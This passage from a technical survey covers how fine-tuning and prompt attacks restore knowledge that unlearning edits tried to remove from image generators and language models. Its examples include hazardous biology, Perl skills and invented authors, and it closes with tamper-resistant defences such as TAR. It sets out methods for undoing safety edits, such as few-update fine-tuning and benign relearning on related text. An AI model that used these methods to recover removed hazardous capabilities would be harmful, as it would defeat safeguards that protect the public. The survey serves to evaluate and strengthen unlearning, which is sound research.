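This doesn't depend on the picture, so the weight will start to move whatever the user trains on. But if the user's pictures contain nothing in this direction, so that $x_0 = 0$, the error is lowest at $w = 1/\sqrt{1-\alpha}$, where the model treats everything in this direction as noise and removes it. The weight has then changed without bringing the concept back. The theorem therefore shows only that fine-tuning disturbs the erased directions, not that it restores what used to be there.

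Another explanation is the location of the edit. Aladawi and colleagues compared the two versions of Erased Stable Diffusion. When the edit was in the cross-attention layers, Van Gogh's style never returned and golf balls returned at the fourth checkpoint. When it was in the other layers, the style returned at the sixth checkpoint and golf balls at the first. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning undoes edits to these other layers more directly because it changes the same weights.

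That can't fully explain the results for Unified Concept Editing, which also edits cross-attention. Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned only those layers, so training changed the edited weights, yet the erased celebrities appeared in at most 0.4% of images. They suspect that the erasure lasts because the method redirects each name to a more general concept, such as "a celebrity". Training on other people's names is unlikely to change that, but training on the erased concept can bring it back. In Liu and Zhang's tests, DreamBooth took chain saws from 0% to 98.5% on a model edited with this method.

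## How quickly fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge in language models

Fine-tuning can restore much of a language model's unlearned knowledge within 16 updates, and sometimes within one. The broadest evidence comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, in which Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) edited Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They used eight unlearning methods and saved eight versions of the model at different stages of each edit. Another model, published by the developers of the TAR method, brought the total to 65.

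### Eight methods and eleven attacks

Five of the methods disrupt the model's activations on the forget data, as RMU does. Gradient difference instead raises the loss on the forget data while lowering it on the retain data. ELM trains the model to write like one that lacks the knowledge, and TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during the edit.

Five of the eleven attacks in Che and colleagues' study change only the prompt. Two of these use gradients to search for an effective string of words, two search without gradients, and one is a handwritten prompt. Che and colleagues call the other six "tampering" attacks, although only four of them change the weights. One of the four deletes the least important weights, one fine-tunes on encyclopaedia text, and two fine-tune on biology text, either with LoRA or by updating every weight. The remaining two tampering attacks add an optimised perturbation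 to the model's internal activations.

The table shows each model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 0.25. For each method, it shows the version that best balanced removing the knowledge with keeping general ability. The last column shows the quality of the model's longer answers on other subjects, rated from 0 to 1.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Quality of long answers |
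|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

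Most of the edits resisted prompt attacks well. The most effective prompt attack raised the circuit-breaking model's score by only two percentage points, but tampering raised it from 0.26 to 0.66. ELM had the lowest score before the attacks, and tampering returned it to the unedited model's level.

TAR is the only method that stayed close to guessing, but it left a model that often couldn't write fluent text. Che and colleagues capture this cost in a single score. Let $H$ and $H'$ be the hazardous-knowledge scores before and after the edit, and let $U$ and $U'$ be general ability, with long answers counting for half and two exams for a quarter each. The score is

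$$\frac{(H - H') - (U - U')}{H - 0.25}$$

A perfect edit scores 1 and the unedited model scores 0. The score is the drop in the hazardous score minus the drop in general ability, divided by 0.45. TAR lowered the hazardous score by 0.42 and general ability by 0.38, so it scores about 0.09. Circuit breaking lowered them by 0.44 and 0.01, so it scores 0.96. The score doesn't measure resistance to attacks, and fine-tuning can largely undo the method that scores best.

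The paper reports that all its fine-tuning attacks took 16 updates or fewer, but its appendix lists four that took 25 or 50, so some of the highest scores in the table may have needed more than 16. This discrepancy doesn't affect the most striking result, which is that a single update, averaged over a batch of passages, raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The passages covered ordinary biology without the hazardous material, so the model can hardly have learned the answers from them.

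### Estimating the effect of unknown prompts

The tampering column is the most relevant for an open release. Che and colleagues argue that it is also useful for a model that stays on its owner's servers. Evaluators can't test prompt attacks that don't exist yet, but they can fine-tune a copy of the model and measure how much of the unlearned knowledge returns.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. On 60, it did at least as well as an unpublished prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, whose details most of the research team didn't know. The fine-tuning estimate is conservative in that it usually errs toward too much recovery.

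It can be wrong by a large margin, as circuit breaking shows, and a cleverer prompt could still beat it. The 65 models also all come from one base model, and most are successive stages of the same eight edits, so they are less varied than one might expect from 65 models.

Fine-tuning on biology is worse than milder tampering at showing which models are most vulnerable to prompt attacks. The success of attacks that deleted weights or fine-tuned on encyclopaedia text correlated more closely with the success of prompt attacks. An evaluator could reasonably run both kinds of attack, using fine-tuning on biology for a cautious estimate and the milder ones to compare models.

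### Resistance and collapse

TAR's low score after the attacks could mean that the knowledge was hard to restore, or that the model could no longer do much of anything. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) examined this problem across twelve unlearning methods in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They ran the same small fine-tuning attack on eleven edited copies of Llama 3.1 8B and measured general knowledge as well as the target knowledge. The table shows scores for seven of the eleven before and after the attack.

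| Edit | Hazardous biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, not attacked | 0.698 | 0.657 |
| RSV | 0.705 → 0.705 | 0.657 → 0.664 |
| DPO | 0.641 → 0.698 | 0.641 → 0.657 |
| NPO | 0.529 → 0.694 | 0.629 → 0.647 |
| RMU | 0.329 → 0.694 | 0.647 → 0.646 |
| Adaptive RMU | 0.269 → 0.687 | 0.614 → 0.646 |
| LoKU+FILA | 0.234 → 0.248 | 0.253 → 0.259 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.247 → 0.247 | 0.268 → 0.287 |

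Gradient ascent trains the model to do badly on the forget data, and here it ruined everything else too, leaving the model's score on general subjects close to guessing. That damage doesn't show in the biology column, where gradient ascent looks like the safest edit because the attack recovered nothing. The attack also recovered nothing after RSV, because RSV hadn't removed anything. The edits that removed the target knowledge and left a working model all lost nearly their whole effect under the attack.

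Here, retraining brought an RMU-edited model back to within half a percentage point of its unedited score. The model is closely related to the one Che and colleagues tested, so RMU's 0.57 in their tests is now weaker evidence that it permanently removed some of the knowledge.

TRIAGE, the framework that Ataee and Triantafillou propose, tries to tell these cases apart from inside the model. For a body of text $C$ and a weight $\theta_i$, it averages the squared gradient of the loss:

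$$F_i = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

This measures how sensitive the loss on that text is to that weight. TRIAGE then computes the relative change in the sensitivities of all the weights, $\|F - F'\| / \|F\|$, where $F$ lists them before the edit and $F'$ after it. It does this separately for the forget data, harmless text from the same field, and general text.

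For RMU, the change was 7.05% on the forget data, 6.04% on the neighbouring text and 0.24% on general text. For gradient ascent, it was 4.17%, 6.86% and 15.26%. An edit that causes such a large change on general text has probably damaged the whole model, and TRIAGE labels it "globally destructive". If the change is under 1.5% on all three kinds of text, TRIAGE treats the edit as having done nothing.

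An evaluator could identify the collapsed models in the table much more easily by testing them on general subjects. A stronger reason to use TRIAGE is that it might predict recovery before anyone runs an attack. Among the eight edits that didn't collapse the model, larger changes on the forget data were associated with more recovery (a correlation of 0.76). But eight data points are too few to rely on, and the three edits that had no effect probably account for much of the pattern.

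A collapsed model can sometimes recover. On Zephyr 7B, another open-weight model, the attack on the gradient ascent edit recovered 16.5 percentage points, probably because retraining had partly repaired the model.

Reporting only the points recovered can be badly misleading. In the table, the attack restored less than six points of biology after DPO, but DPO had removed less than six. On Qwen3-32B, a larger model, ten of the twelve methods left the biology score no lower than before the edit, and the attack changed almost nothing. All ten edits could look robust in a paper that reported only the change. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this by comparing two methods at stages where their scores before the attack are nearly equal, and by looking at the final score as well as the change.

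More recent methods have slowed recovery in tests on questions about invented authors. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models edited with gradient ascent or NPO recovered quickly, while its own method held out longer but did worse than a model retrained without the forget data. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how the edit computes its updates, and its best version stayed close to such a retrained model throughout the attack. That is a good result, but the attacker was fairly weak, with only a tenth of the forget data. The method in *BLADE* (2026) beat seven others in one test before any attack, but one pass of retraining on the forget data worsened the results of both it and its closest rival.

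### Removing a programming skill

The hazardous-knowledge tests use multiple-choice questions, so they can't show whether retraining restores the ability to perform a task. Proud and Fram tested this with Perl by running the programs that the model wrote. They aimed to remove at least half of Qwen3-8B's ability in Perl while keeping the drop in its Python and Bash success rates below ten percentage points each.

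An RMU-style edit to a single layer did this in all five runs. In each run, the model then regained at least half of the lost ability after fine-tuning on eight examples. For instance, if an edit had cut the success rate from 94% to 41%, eight examples would have raised it to at least about 68%.

Editing more layers made it hard to stop at the right point. In one run that edited all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems the model solved declined slowly for hundreds of updates, then fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six updates. RepNoise caused a similar drop in a single update. When Proud and Fram tried to stop the all-layer edit as it ran, three of five runs damaged Bash too much before Perl had fallen far enough. They then added Bash to the retain data, but the same thing happened in all five new runs.

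The eight-example result covers only the narrow edits. A broader edit might take longer to reverse, but that would be of little use to a developer who had promised to leave Bash unchanged.

### Facts that a model recognises but doesn't state

An edited model may also reveal a fact without retraining if someone asks in the right way. Proud and Fram trained two versions of Qwen3-8B to refuse certain geography questions, and both refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" The researchers then had a much smaller model suggest answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa, and asked the edited models yes or no whether each was the capital. When the suggestions included the right answer, the edited models rated it highest 90.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.2% for the unedited model.

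This result is good evidence that the facts were still in the model, but the procedure is a poor way to extract them. It found the answer 83.7% of the time over all 159 questions, including those where no suggestion was right. Taking the small model's most common suggestion would have done slightly better, at 85.2%.

RMU produced a similar split between two tests of the same facts. After the deepest edits, the model preferred the true completion of a sentence only 47% to 60% of the time, but it still picked out the true answer for every fact when tested with yes-or-no questions. All of these edits damaged the model's other abilities more than Proud and Fram allowed, so the facts remained recognisable even after edits too destructive to release.

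Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that the form of the question also mattered after retraining. They could easily get an RMU-edited model to answer multiple-choice questions again, but couldn't effectively get it to complete sentences. The same may be true of other multiple-choice results. A model that scores 0.57 after an attack can pick out many correct answers, but it might not be able to write useful instructions. The Perl result is more worrying because the model had to produce working code.

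### Benign relearning

Hu and colleagues showed that retraining can restore answers that the training text doesn't contain, which they called benign relearning. Their attacker has the edited model, but not the original model or the complete forget data. The attacker trains the edited model on loosely related text, which may be public information or a harmless part of the forget data, and then asks it about unlearned material that the text doesn't cover.

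In one experiment, researchers made a small model called Phi-1.5 forget ten invented authors. When asked for the famous books of one of them, the original model had named "Le Petit Sultan", but the edited model made up a title, "Tensor Law". The researchers then retrained the edited model on questions and answers that mentioned only one of the author's books, "Promise by the Seine", and the model named "Le Petit Sultan" again.

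In another experiment, a model edited to forget Harry Potter was retrained on excerpts from the books that left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked who campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" after the edit and "Hermione Granger" after the retraining.

On both collections, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against light edits and less often against heavier ones. With the invented authors, the success rate fell when the attacker retrained for more than 40 updates.

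Hu and colleagues also tested whether retraining on general public text restores hazardous knowledge. A language model rated the relevance of the answers to the questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The rating was 1.27 after a gradient ascent edit and 6.2 after retraining. It doesn't measure whether the answers were correct or usable.

Their explanation is that unlearning makes each word of the forgotten text less likely but leaves the links between words in place. To test this, they trained a model on lists of common first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then edited it until it never produced the pair. They then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the original lists had repeated the pair seven times, it came back in 8% of tests after 7 updates, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. When the pair had appeared only once, it never came back.

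Hu and colleagues also varied the retraining text. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, while lists of women's names restored it 20% of the time and gibberish 9%. They concluded that retraining works better when the text is more closely related to what the model forgot. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" also restored the pair only 9% of the time, which fits this conclusion poorly because the text contained the crucial name.

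### Sentence form and shared topic

The Japanese result makes more sense if the form of the text matters as well as its content. Yoon and colleagues made the case for this in 2026, with the experiment in which other authors' names restored the forgotten names and other facts about the forgotten authors did not. They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character changes $d$ needed to turn one sentence into another:

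$$\text{similarity}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of characters in $s$. "Trumpet" and "trumpets" differ by one character out of eight, so their similarity is 0.875. Questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten questions, while questions about the same authors' lives averaged 0.23.

Yoon and colleagues traced the effect to the wording of the answers. Nearly every forgotten answer began with a stock phrase like "The full name of the author is" before giving the name. During unlearning, the loss rose much faster on this phrase than on the name, which suggests that the model was mostly learning not to begin the sentence. Retraining on other authors' names taught it to begin the sentence again, and the forgotten name followed. Gradients in the edited model support this explanation. The gradient from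 the forgotten names pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient from other authors' names, and was much less aligned with the gradient from other facts about the forgotten authors.

This is convincing for the invented authors, where the questions follow a rigid pattern, but it is less clear how far it extends to ordinary text. In the three benchmarks that Yoon and colleagues re-examined, the retraining texts all had similarities between 0.18 and 0.23, so similarity varied too little to explain much.

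Other results do support the narrower point that the fine-tuning data needn't match the forgotten topic. Yoon and colleagues cite an experiment by Deeb and Roger in which training on subjects such as chemistry restored forgotten knowledge of business. *Beyond Forgetting* tested edits related to RMU on the hazardous-knowledge benchmark and found that retraining on one of its subjects also restored knowledge of another. Edits of this kind shift the activations for every forgotten subject in a similar way, so retraining on one subject may well help restore the others.

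This makes screening harder for a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. The company can reject training data about a person whose details its model has unlearned, but it has no obvious reason to reject a list of questions about other people.

As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues also tried having GPT-4o rewrite the forget questions in many forms before the edit, so that the model couldn't pass the test by suppressing one stock phrase. After 50 updates of unlearning on the rewritten questions, retraining on other authors' names no longer brought back any forgotten names. The edit also did less damage. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on the retain data was 0.41, compared with 0.10 after the ordinary edit. They didn't test an attacker who can train directly on the forgotten names.

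## Whether recovery shows that the knowledge was still there

When fine-tuning on examples brings a target back, either the edit had only hidden the knowledge or the examples taught it again. The restored output doesn't show which happened, because either could produce it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a definition of removal that makes the question precise. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a second world in which it dates from 1949, and in which developers train and edit the same model in the same way. If the edit removes the fact, the edited weights in the two worlds should differ only by the random variation found in any training run. With $Y$ as the true answer, $\theta$ as the weights before the edit and $U$ as the edit, the condition is

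$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much the edited weights would help someone predict the answer.

This is a strict standard. A model that has learned never to say "1948" fails it, because in the other world it would have learned never to say "1949". The standard is also impractical to check directly, so researchers either compare the edited model with one that never had the knowledge, or test it on facts that the attacker didn't supply.

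### Running the same attack on a control

A retrained control has never seen the forget data, so anything it learns during an attack must come from the attacker's examples and its own general abilities. If the same attack recovers more of the knowledge from the edited model than from the control, the edit probably left some of that knowledge in place.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, ran this comparison on small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and tried to make the model forget 500 of its 5,000 airplane pictures. After several of the edits, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was about 50%, close to the control's. They then fine-tuned the edited models and the control on the retain data alone, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on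 those pictures rose to nearly 100% in the edited models and stayed at about 50% in the control.

This is very good evidence that the edits had left information in the weights. The training data didn't contain the forgotten pictures, and the control learned nothing about them from the same data.

The result depends on which pictures the model had to forget. Siddiqui and colleagues chose atypical airplanes, which a classifier tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. When they chose typical airplanes, the control classified nearly all of them correctly without having trained on them, so there was no gap for the attack to reveal. The edits also had a narrower aim than concept erasure, because they were supposed to remove the influence of 500 particular pictures while the other 4,500 airplanes stayed in the retain data. The experiment therefore doesn't show how an edit that removes airplanes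 altogether would compare with its control.

### A missing digit and missing faces

Mandal and Gottwald (*UNO*, 2025, updated 2026) made the comparison for whole categories. They trained one small image generator on handwritten digits, then removed the digit 1, and trained another on celebrity portraits, then removed faces labelled male. Their method, also called UNO, trains on the retain data while pushing the retain and forget gradients towards right angles, so that learning from one set of data interferes less with learning from the other.

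The attack fine-tuned each edited model on 20 forgotten images for 50 updates. If $p_0$ and $p_{50}$ are the fractions of generated images showing the target before and after the attack, and $q_0$ and $q_{50}$ are the same fractions for the retrained control, the score is

$$\frac{|p_{50}-p_0|}{|q_{50}-q_0|}$$

A score of 1 means the edited model regained as much as the control learned. For the digit models, the table also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures damage by comparing generated images with real ones. Lower is better, and the original model's FID was 20.7.

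| Edit | FID, digits | Relearning score, digits | Relearning score, faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 612.3 | 0.000 | Model failed |
| Alternating ascent and descent | 266.9 | 0.315 | Model failed |
| Feature unlearning | 25.1 | 0.261 | 1.443 |
| Gradient surgery | 23.0 | 0.288 | 1.329 |
| UNO | 21.8 | 0.270 | 1.357 |
| UNO-S | 21.8 | 0.288 | 1.529 |

The edited face models relearned faster than the control, which suggests that they still held information about male faces. The edited digit models relearned more slowly, which Mandal and Gottwald take as a sign that the digit was unlearned.

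That conclusion seems too generous. A model that had simply lost the digit 1 should learn it about as fast as a model that never had it, and score about 1. A score of 0.27 means the edit made the digit harder to learn than it is for a model that never had it. Perhaps the weights now steer away from 1s, in which case they still depend on what a 1 looks like, and the edit fails the strict definition of removal even though it resists the attack. General damage can also lower the score, so the relearning score alone can't separate these cases. Gradient ascent scored zero because it wrecked the model, and alternating ascent and descent scored about the same as UNO even though it also did a lot of damage.

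The control also learned the digit quickly. Each score comes from 128 generated images, and the published digit scores fit whole numbers of images if the control gained 111. In that case, a model that had never seen a 1 would have been generating little else after 50 updates on 20 pictures. Someone who got that result from an edited model, without running the control, could easily have concluded that the edit had left the model's knowledge of the digit intact.

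The face scores are likewise consistent with a gain of 70 images for the control and 93 to 107 for the edited models. That gap is probably too large to come from the choice of images alone. But Mandal and Gottwald ran each attack only once, and the four scores share one control, so an unusually slow control run would have raised all of them. Repeating the experiment with several controls would help.

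### Savings

Psychologists have used the same comparison since at least 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus described what they now call savings. People relearn seemingly forgotten material faster than they first learned it.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, looked for savings in speech recognition models, which they trained to imitate children who are adopted abroad and lose their first language. In one experiment, they trained a model on German speech, then switched it abruptly to French. Its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word, using its old German decoder, fell to 25.9%. Accuracy with shuffled audio was 25.4%, so the model was getting almost nothing from the German audio.

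A model that had learned German and then French was trained on German again, and it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer updates than a model that had only learned French. This advantage could have come from having learned any two languages, so another model was trained on English and then French for comparison. The former German model needed 12.8% fewer updates than that one. Learning English first therefore saved only about 1.7% of the updates, and most of the advantage came from having learned German.

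The saving is modest, even though the model had learned German. Detecting a saving this small requires a control, and an evaluator who looked only for dramatic recoveries would miss it.

Faster relearning also doesn't show that the knowledge survived. Plantinga and colleagues swapped layers between the former German model and the French one, and the advantage shrank most when they swapped the earliest layers. Those layers process raw features of sound, before the model identifies speech sounds. The former German model seems to have kept features suited to the sounds of German, which help with relearning the language but aren't knowledge of its words. An edited image generator might likewise relearn French horns faster because it kept some visual features it first learned from them, without having kept a complete representation of a French horn.

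### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger randomly divide the forgotten facts into $T$, which the attacker uses for fine-tuning, and $V$, which only the evaluator has. As long as the two sets are independent, any answers in $V$ that return after fine-tuning must come from the weights, so the design doesn't require a retrained control for every model.

They tried this mainly on Llama 3 8B with four sets of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from unrelated subjects, a filtered version of the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, and the birthdays of invented people. Each attack trained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. The edits were gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each edit so that performance on the retain data fell by no more than 5%.

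Their measure of success is the recovery rate:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the edited model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

For the three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every edit. Deeb and Roger conclude that the edits mostly hid the facts.

The recovery rate slightly overstates the attack's success because a model that knows nothing would still score about 25% on these four-choice questions. If the original model scored 70%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 61.6%, which closes 81% of the gap between guessing and the original score, so the attack would still have recovered most of the knowledge.

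Some or all of the accuracy regained after retraining could come from learning the answer format, because the edits used plain sentences while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger's birthdays data provide a check on this. They ran the same training on a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2% accuracy. Learning the format therefore added at most about six percentage points over guessing, and probably less, since taking the best of many settings would raise the score of a model that was only guessing.

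But the recovery rate was below 35% when gradient difference or training on wrong answers had removed the birthdays, even though the attacker had taught the format just as thoroughly. The objection is right that retraining exposes hidden facts by making the model more likely to answer, but the model still needs to have the facts to answer correctly.

The check is weaker for the other three sets, because there is no version of Llama trained without text about the twentieth century. The answer choices help somewhat. The choices for the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain were 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, which are too close together for a rough sense of history to be enough to pick the right one.

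Deeb and Roger also checked whether the method could find facts they knew were hidden. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze those layers and applied the edit to the second half, so the weights that had learned the birthdays couldn't change. The edit had to suppress some people's birthdays while keeping others', which is much more selective than suppressing the whole subject. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

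This makes a positive result from the method fairly trustworthy, and it makes a negative result some evidence that the knowledge is gone. But an edit could hide each fact in a different part of the network, and Deeb and Roger expect their attack might then fail even though every fact was still there.

### Facts that aren't independent

The design works only if $T$ and $V$ are independent, and small mistakes can break that independence. The first version of the birthday set accidentally gave a few people two different birthdays, and with that version, retraining recovered the forgotten birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the recovery mostly disappeared for two of the three edits.

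Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found a similar problem in the widely used collection of questions about 200 invented authors. They tested Phi-1.5, which came out before the collection existed and so couldn't have been trained on it. After they fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions from the collection, its accuracy on other questions in the collection rose significantly. If Phi-1.5 had been an edited model, an evaluator would have counted the rise as recovered knowledge.

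Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to hidden correlations between the questions. They treat every question as being about a different person, but their set has ten questions about each author. Unless they kept each author's questions together, some of the rise may have come from ordinary overlap. Some may also have come from learning the format. Whatever the cause, without the control this flaw would have looked like a failure to unlearn.

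For skills, it may be impossible to make $T$ and $V$ independent, because any Perl program teaches some Perl that other programs need. The eight examples that Proud and Fram used to restore Perl seem far too few to teach a programming language. But their model still knew Python and Bash, and only a control that had never seen Perl could show how much Perl such a model can learn from eight examples.

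### The cost of a control

Retraining is the main obstacle. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls it computationally infeasible for modern language models, and Mandal and Gottwald left their largest image generator without a control for the same reason. This is a little too pessimistic for models of moderate size, because the filtered language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained come close to retrained controls. But few research groups could pay to train one such model, let alone several to see how much they vary.

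Researchers can avoid repeating the pretraining by adding the facts themselves. They fine-tune a finished model on facts about invented authors, then try to make it forget some of them. To build the control, they only have to repeat the fine-tuning without the authors to be forgotten. *Spectral Unlearning* could therefore include a control for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

Facts added through fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove. In Deeb and Roger's study, the birthdays were the only facts the model had learned that way, and the only ones that two of the edits mostly removed. Controls may therefore be easiest to run in the experiments that are least informative about a real model's knowledge. One set of birthdays is weak evidence for a general rule, and RMU left even those largely recoverable. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a success with invented authors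 carries over to hazardous knowledge.

Researchers can also look for the information without training the model. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. After several kinds of edit, the probes could still tell which texts belonged to the forget data. Probing doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't reintroduce the removed knowledge. But a probe might be picking up differences between the texts, or marks left by the edit, so it also needs a control. Probes can also miss knowledge that remains. Deeb and Roger point out that they do poorly on RMU-edited models from which a clever prompt can still extract the knowledge.

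### Damage and training settings

Damage to a model can make recovery look slower or faster than it should. The edited BERT-Tiny model, for example, took longer to regain a task than a model that had never trained on the task took to learn it. Removing knowledge of the task would not by itself explain the extra time, so slow relearning does not prove removal.

In the opposite case, fine-tuning repairs general damage to the model, and the target knowledge returns with the rest. A small 2026 project, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, fine-tuned six edited versions of Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems. For the RMU version, the hazardous-biology score rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, while the general-subjects score fell slightly. For the gradient difference version, the biology score rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but the general-subjects score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. The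 project treats the second result as confounded because the whole model had improved.

The recovery is certainly confounded as a measure of how the edit affected biology specifically. It is still evidence about whether the knowledge was removed, because school mathematics contains very little biology. The training most likely repaired a model that had lost the ability to use its knowledge, including its knowledge of biology. The project also warns against reading too much into the scores. In a small sample of answers recovered by a different attack, only 40% to 47% came with reasoning that supported them.

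The result of an attack also depends on its training settings. RepNoise is an edit designed to resist fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger had to search more widely than usual for settings that worked against it. With good settings, the edited model did as well as the original after the same training. A badly chosen learning rate can also hide a real difference in a comparison with a control, as in the one-weight model used earlier to explain recovery time.

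Even the scoring method can change the conclusion. Feng and colleagues retrained edited models and scored the same biology questions in two ways. Accuracy largely returned to the original model's level when they scored the most probable answer letter, but recovered much less when they scored the most probable answer text, particularly after an edit called NPO. They recommend reporting results for several formats.

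### When the baseline attack is informative

A developer deciding whether to release a model only needs to know whether the attack succeeds, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the knowledge stayed in the weights needs a result that relearning can't explain.

A result is most convincing when the training data couldn't have supplied the answer and a model without the knowledge gains little from the same data. The CIFAR-10 experiment meets both conditions. Deeb and Roger's results for real-world facts meet the first, and their birthday results give some evidence for the second. When the attacker trains on the target itself, the evidence has to be a difference in speed or final performance between the edited model and the control, and that difference should hold across several runs and learning rates.

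A failed attack requires more checks to interpret. The same attack should work on a model known to still contain the target, like the one with the frozen layers. Otherwise, the attack may simply have been weak. The edited model should also learn other new things at a normal rate. Proud and Fram's test with invented facts is an easy way to check this, and would catch a model like the one that could no longer draw digits after gradient ascent.

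Nobody has a proper control for French horns in Stable Diffusion, and training one would be expensive. A rough substitute would be to teach the edited model an unfamiliar instrument of similar complexity, using the same number of photographs and the same settings. If French horns came back in 20 updates and the new instrument took 500, it would be hard to believe that the model was learning both from scratch. If both took 50, the French horn's return would be very weak evidence about what the edit had left behind.

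## Defences built for attackers who can change the weights

Most developers of safety edits did not plan for fine-tuning, so fine-tuning undoes their edits. A smaller group of researchers has tried to build in tamper resistance. They have reported models that withstand hundreds or thousands of updates, but these models have usually proved less resistant when other people ran the attacks. The strongest results so far come from keeping the target out of the training data.

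### Simulating the attack during training

Henderson and colleagues proposed that developers play the attacker while they train. Their procedure, meta-learned adversarial censoring, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted task for $K$ updates, then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will do worse. If $\ell_d$ is the loss on a task the model should keep, and $\ell_k$ is the copy's loss on the unwanted task after $k$ updates, the adjustment lowers

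$$\ell_d - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell_k$$

The minus sign favours weights that still do badly on the unwanted task after training on it. Ideally, fine-tuning from those weights gets stuck in a poor solution to that task, while the wanted task stays easy.

On a yes-or-no task, a model could get a very high loss by always giving the wrong answer, and an attacker would only have to reverse the answers. Before measuring the loss, the procedure therefore lets the simulated attacker rescale or reverse the outputs. Henderson and colleagues also accept that a real attacker could reset part of the network and retrain it, which would lose some of the value of the pretrained weights.

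Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama 3 8B Instruct. Their method, TAR, starts with an ordinary edit that scrambles the model's activations on the forget data. It then runs 750 rounds of training against simulated attacks of 64 updates each, with the objective

$$\min_\theta \;\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

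Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack, and $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attack fails to restore the target. The second term penalises changes to the model's predictions and activations on the retain data, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the two terms. ResAlign, the defence for image generators, also simulates fine-tuning, but by users who aren't trying to restore the target.

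Computing the exact gradient would require backpropagating through all 64 simulated updates. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift of the weights, so it computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to raise the attacker's loss directly, as the earlier method did, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the attacker's first few updates, but it quickly fell again. TAR instead maximises entropy, which pushes the attacked model to spread its probability evenly over possible next words. In training, this eventually held off the simulated attacker for the whole attack.

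Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 updates long. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, averaged over the attacks. Guessing would score 25%. The last column shows accuracy on general knowledge questions outside the edited subject, before and after TAR.

| Hazardous subject | Unedited model | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge |
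|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
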